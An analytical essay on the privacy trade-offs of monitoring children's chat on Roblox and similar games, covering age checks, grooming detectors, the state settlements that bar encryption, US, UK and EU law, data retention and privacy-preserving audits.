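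The 30-day limit comes from Roblox's *Why are you receiving this notice?*, which adds that Roblox itself has no access to the face scans. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a promise in Roblox's privacy policy to delete age-estimation images once the check is complete. But as ConductAtlas points out, the policy gives no retention period for most kinds of data, so a parent cannot find out how long Roblox keeps chat.

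Besides facial data, Persona may hold a user's approximate location, inferred from their IP address, and information from public records and social media, according to its *Privacy Policy*. Roblox's safety chief, Matt Kaufman, said the company chose age estimation partly because it "minimised the collection of personal information", according to SBS's *Roblox to introduce age-guessing tech ahead of Australia's youth social media ban* (2025). Age estimation does collect less than asking everyone for a passport would, but it collects more than the birth date that most users previously gave.

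Fortnite collects less speech because voice recordings stay on players' devices unless someone makes a report. On a Minecraft community server, the operator can keep the chat log, and a child may not know who the operator is.

### What a leak or a wrongful report could do

An offender with a leaked chat log could learn which children are lonely, what they like and where they go to school. After a leak, a child can't change their face or birth date the way they could change a password.

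Companies that check identities have already had security failures. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, an identity-check company whose clients included TikTok and Uber, had left login details exposed online for more than a year. In October 2025 Discord announced that hackers had attacked an outside company that handled its customer support, and might have obtained photos of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. A rule requiring companies to delete documents after the automated check would not have protected these users, because their documents were in the appeals system.

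A wrongful report can do lasting damage too. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's groin so that a doctor could examine an infection. Google's software flagged the photos, and Google closed the father's account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

Roblox also belongs to Lantern, a programme in which companies share signals about suspected offenders, and its agreement with the Nevada Attorney General requires it to remain a member. Sharing helps when an offender moves from one service to another, but a mistake at one company could lead several others to investigate the same innocent person.

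### The case for monitoring

Supporters of monitoring argue that children seldom report grooming, often because they trust the groomer, so somebody else has to notice it. Software can also connect messages sent weeks apart that look harmless one at a time. An investigator for Nevada's attorney general told the Associated Press that most predatory contact takes place in chat rooms and instant messages (Hill, in *Roblox gaming platform reaches $12 million settlement with Nevada enhancing youth protections*).

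Police also need evidence. When a European legal exemption for scanning messages was about to expire in March 2026, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the privacy site anoni.net, reports that a coalition of children's rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, argues that software for matching known abuse images is effective and preserves privacy.

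The argument about image matching is sound, because the software compares an image's digital fingerprint with a list, which reveals almost nothing about images that do not match. But it has little relevance to Roblox, where users cannot send images in chat. A grooming detector has to interpret ordinary words, so it intrudes more on privacy and makes more mistakes.

### The objections and the replies to them

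The German Bar Association opposes scanning people's messages without specific grounds for suspicion. Its president, Stefan von Raumer, says that scanning is not lawful just because companies do it voluntarily, and that a judge should first approve a search of a particular suspect's messages (Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have also urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against such scanning.

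A rule that let platforms monitor conversations only when they already had a reason for suspicion would prevent most false accusations. It would also miss many cases of grooming, because platforms often first suspect grooming through monitoring. Opponents of monitoring everyone can reply that player reports, police tips and limits on who may contact a child also help, and don't require reading every conversation.

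These critics mainly worry about private messages. A child who types in a busy Roblox server is already talking to strangers, so a filter on that chat takes away little privacy. Sentinel, Roblox's grooming detector, intrudes more because it combines a user's messages over time into a record that no other player could compile.

Monitoring may also stop children from talking about sexuality, self-harm or abuse at home. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Most of those readers were not children playing games, so the finding is only suggestive. Children who are bullied in badly moderated chat may also stop talking. But a child who tells a friend about abuse at home especially needs privacy, and an automatic alert to the parents could reach the abuser.

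Errors may fall mainly on certain groups. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. An overall error rate can hide this. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1,000 of a million harmless users, or 0.1%. If 550 of those flagged belong to a minority of 100,000, the rate is 0.55% in that group and 0.05% among everyone else, so a member of the minority is 11 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

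A company could also use chat it collected for safety to choose advertisements or train unrelated AI models, and a government could later demand the chat for other investigations. Technical limits on access help prevent reuse by the company, but they don't help against a valid court order.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from abuse, which is a reason to monitor their conversations, and from arbitrary interference with their privacy, which is a reason to limit that monitoring. In 2021 the committee that oversees the convention advised that digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or secret. The United States has not ratified the convention, but these limits on surveillance are sound in any country.

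How closely a platform monitors children's conversations should depend on their age and the setting. Close monitoring is easy to justify when a nine-year-old is talking with strangers. It is much harder to justify when two 16-year-olds who know each other from school are talking privately, and a platform could reasonably wait for a report before anyone reads that conversation.

### What "continue to not encrypt" means

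Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. With encryption in transit, a child's device scrambles the message and Roblox's server unscrambles it. A stranger on the same Wi-Fi network cannot read it, but Roblox can filter it, score it and give it to the police.

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages, so Sentinel could not score them on the company's servers. The company could still see who wrote to whom and when, and a child could still report a message.

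Roblox agreed in its settlement with the Alabama Attorney General to "continue to not encrypt" communications involving minors, and in its agreement with Nevada that it "shall not encrypt" them. Neither agreement defines "encrypt." Taken literally, both would ban even encryption in transit, which would expose children's messages to anyone who intercepted them.

The states almost certainly did not intend that. Alabama's agreement requires Roblox to protect personal information by means such as encryption, and chat often contains personal information. The word "continue" also refers to what Roblox already does, which very probably includes encryption in transit. Nevada's agreement has no such wording, but its stated purpose is to improve child safety, and the terms that follow require Roblox to monitor and filter chat. Both agreements therefore appear to prohibit end-to-end encryption and any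 other encryption that would stop Roblox from reading messages.

Both states said the aim was to help police combat exploitation and trafficking (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces $12.2 Million Settlement with Roblox* (2026); Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Legal Agreement with Roblox* (2026)). The terms cover an entire group chat if even one member is a 17-year-old, and neither agreement limits them to children in that state. Roblox could still offer end-to-end encryption to groups of adults, but a child whom the age check mistook for an adult could then end up in a chat that nobody could moderate.

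The ban on end-to-end encryption is sensible for chat with strangers in a game, where encryption would protect little because every player in the server receives the messages anyway. The ban does more harm in private conversations, because a dishonest employee or a hacker who got into Roblox's systems could read what a teenager wrote to a parent.

Some people propose a compromise called client-side scanning, in which the device checks a message before encrypting it. In 2021 a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued that this amounts to bulk interception carried out on every device. Client-side scanning would also give offenders a copy of the detector, which they could use to test ways of evading it.

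### American and British rules on children's data

The main American rule, made under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, generally requires services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. The rule now covers face templates and government identity numbers. Companies cannot keep a child's data indefinitely and must have a written policy that sets a timeframe for deleting it. They also need a parent's separate consent to share the data with third parties, unless the service depends on that sharing.

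Under an exception relevant to chat, the rule does not treat a service as collecting personal information from a child's posts if the service takes reasonable steps to remove nearly all of it before the posts become public and deletes it from its own records. Roblox's filter removes such information before posts appear, but a company that keeps the original messages as evidence would have trouble meeting the deletion requirement.

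Face checks raised another problem, because a service may not know that it needs a parent's consent until it has checked the child's age. In February 2026 the commission said it would not act against services that collected data without consent solely to determine ages, if they met conditions such as deleting the data promptly. The rule does not protect teenagers aged 13 to 17.

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has a children's code that covers everyone under 18. Under the code, services should put the child's best interests first, collect only the data they need and use high privacy settings by default. If parents can monitor a child, the child should see an obvious sign of it. The regulator's 2024 guidance on content moderation adds that services should tell users how moderation uses their data, check the moderation for accuracy and bias, and let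 people challenge decisions.

A 2025 British law, the Data (Use and Access) Act, makes monitoring easier to justify. It recognises safeguarding children as a legitimate reason to use personal data, so a company relying on that reason does not have to weigh it against users' interests each time. The company must still show that the processing is necessary, which would be hard if a less intrusive method worked as well.

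### Europe's exemption for voluntary scanning

EU law protects the confidentiality of private electronic messages. Since 2021 a temporary exemption has let companies scan them voluntarily for child sexual abuse, but it lapsed for almost four months after 3 April 2026. On 26 March the European Parliament had rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, after talks with the member states failed (European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026)).

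The member states then sent the text back for another vote in July. Under the rules for that stage, it would pass unless at least 360 members voted to reject it. Only 314 did, while 276 voted against rejection. A ban on scanning for grooming also failed, although members voted for it by 346 to 254. The figures come from *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes mass scanning. The new exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028.

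The exemption's conditions are stricter than most platforms' own rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), companies cannot use the exemption to scan speech or end-to-end encrypted messages. Grooming detectors must rely on objective risk factors, such as a difference in age, and a person must confirm a suspicion of grooming before the company reports it. Companies must delete data as soon as they no longer strictly need it, including when they find nothing suspicious. They can keep data on a suspected case for at most 12 months.

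Software that scans text must detect patterns without being able to "deduce the substance" of a message. Sentinel arguably meets that condition because it compares lists of numbers. A large language model that reads a conversation and explains why it looks like grooming probably does not, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

Companies that use the exemption must also publish their false-positive figures, with the first reports due around the end of January 2027. The regulation does not require them to estimate how much abuse they miss.

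It is unclear how much of this applies to games. The exemption concerns "interpersonal" communications, in which the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. On Roblox, the matchmaking system largely decides who is in a server, so the confidentiality rules may not cover open game chat, which would then need no exemption. The rules are much more likely to cover private messages and calls between trusted friends.

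The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) says a channel in an online game could be too minor a feature to count as a communications service. But it says to interpret this exception narrowly, for features that people barely use, and Roblox users send billions of messages a day. In *VGE considerations on the ePR trialogue discussions* (2023), the industry group Video Games Europe welcomed a clearer exclusion for channels open to all players. That exclusion was part of a proposed law that the European Commission has since withdrawn.

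Reuter lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that scan voluntarily. Roblox may be missing from the list because it believes its chat falls outside the rules, or because it relies on another legal basis, such as users' consent. If Roblox's private voice calls fall under the rules, the exemption would not cover its voice classifier.

The permanent law could change all of this. At least nine member states want companies to be able to look for grooming as well as images, while the Parliament wants searches limited to specific suspects and known material, and approved in advance. Negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. But according to the German Bar Association, Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, has now proposed dropping the explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary scanning rules. Negotiators planned to finish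 on 8 December 2026, but at the start of that month they still disagreed on the main points.

### Limits on age-check data

Alabama and Nevada let Roblox and its suppliers use age-check data only to determine a user's age, prevent fraud and "support User safety". The last purpose is vague, and could cover keeping a banned offender's face scan to recognise them if they return, or using children's selfies to train a new safety model. A list of permitted safety uses would have been better.

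| | Alabama | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Suppliers must delete the data as soon as reasonably practicable | Roblox may keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary |
| Sharing | No specific ban | Only with companies that perform the age checks |

Neither agreement sets a number of days. "As soon as reasonably practicable" could mean seconds for a selfie, but a supplier that wanted to study errors or fraud might argue that it allows months. Nevada's independent assessor could test the promise by creating accounts, completing the checks and searching the supplier's systems and backups for the images.

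Nevada also requires Roblox to keep using behaviour to check users' ages, and to withdraw chat from anyone who seems to be in the wrong age group until they pass another check. Roblox therefore has to continue analysing how children play after it has deleted their photos.

### Designs that need less data

A platform can avoid some monitoring by leaving out features, as Roblox does with images in chat and with chat outside games for children under nine. It could go further and let young children choose only from preset phrases, which would leave almost nothing to monitor. But children would lose some of the fun of playing together, and some might move to other apps.

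Another option is for the user's phone to estimate their age and send the platform only an age group, so no photo would leave the phone. But an adult with control of the phone could alter the app to report "9 to 12", and the platform would have no image to recheck. On-device age checks are therefore safer to rely on for keeping children out of adult areas than for keeping adults out of children's chat.

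A device could also warn a child about a suspicious message without telling the company. This would suit private chats between older teenagers. The company would not learn about the offender, though, and could not tell how often the warnings were wrong.

### Keeping chat for 30 days or a year

The imaginary platform from the earlier detector test has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are grooming. It flags 90 of these and misses ten, which adds up to 3,650 missed cases a year. The company keeps the flagged conversations as evidence, whatever its general policy on keeping conversations. Suppose that in 1,000 of the missed cases the child eventually tells someone who contacts the police, 300 of them within 30 days, 500 later in the first year, and 200 after that.

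A third option is to keep all conversations for 30 days but only the riskiest 1% for a year. The table assumes that this 1% includes 90% of the grooming that the detector missed.

| | All chat for 30 days | All chat for a year | 30 days, plus a year for the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in storage | 300 million | 3.65 billion | 334 million |
| Missed cases where police can get the chat | 300 | 800 | 750 |
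| Extra conversations stored per extra case | – | 6.7 million | 74,000 |

Police can ask an American company to preserve an account's records for 90 days and then renew the request, and Roblox has promised both states to discuss longer extensions. But a request made on day 31 can't recover chat that the company deleted on day 30. Keeping all chat for a year would therefore help in 500 more cases, which is a serious benefit, but it would also expose 12 times as many conversations to hackers, curious staff and unrelated legal demands.

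The third option is clearly the best on these figures, since it gives police nearly as much evidence with a tenth of the storage. But it depends on an assumption about how much of the missed grooming is in the riskiest 1% of conversations. If the share were only 30%, police could get the chat in 450 cases instead of 750, and the argument for keeping more would be stronger. A company should measure this share before choosing. It should also check whether the 1% includes far more harmless conversations from some groups of children than from others, because those children would lose more privacy.

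A company that deletes messages after 30 days could still detect slower grooming if it kept each user's risk scores for longer. The scores reveal less than the messages, but without the messages an analyst could not check whether an old score was fair.

In the EU, a company that relied on the exemption would find it hard to justify storing harmless private chat even for 30 days, because it must delete data as soon as it finds nothing suspicious.

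### Giving auditors access without exposing children

An auditor has to read unflagged conversations to estimate how much grooming the moderation system misses. The weighted sample described earlier needed 119,000 of them. If each had two participants, outsiders would read the messages of up to 238,000 people, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong.

Testing for unequal errors can require even more sensitive data. To check whether a detector wrongly flags Black teenagers more often than other teenagers, an auditor has to know which users are Black, and a platform may have no other reason to collect that information. Volunteers can supply it for a test, although they may differ from other users. Using volunteers is also the best way to test face checks, because an auditor cannot rerun a check on a photo that the supplier has properly deleted.

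The EU exemption makes auditing harder because it permits storing data only for reasons related to suspected abuse, which don't include letting an auditor look for abuse the system missed. The permanent law should allow small random samples to be stored for that purpose, with a short deadline for deleting them.

Auditors can read such samples in a secure review room, a locked-down computer system that lets them take out only approved results. Britain's Office for National Statistics gives researchers access to confidential records in a similar way. Software first replaces usernames and removes names, schools and phone numbers. Auditors then read the chat without being able to copy it, while the system records everything they open. Before any results leave the system, a second person checks that they identify nobody.

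Removing personal details can also remove evidence, since a request for a phone number may reveal an attempt to move a child off the platform. The software should therefore replace the number with a label such as "phone number". A separate child-protection team would hold the key to the real identities and use it only if a reviewer found a child in danger. The auditor should control both the sample of conversations and the room where reviewers read them.

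Published statistics can also reveal something about a child, for example if a table shows one grooming victim among the Arabic-speaking girls of a small town. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to each figure. A setting called ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect what the company publishes. Including any one child's data can make a given result at most e^ε times as likely, or about 1.65 times if ε is 0.5.

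If each child can change a count by at most one, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. With ε at 0.5, the noise is within 6 of zero about 95% of the time. Noise of that size hardly matters for a national total of 1,500 victims, but it makes a local count of 4 useless. Repeated publication also weakens the protection. Four quarterly counts that could include the same child would have a combined ε of 2, which raises the limit to about 7.4 times.
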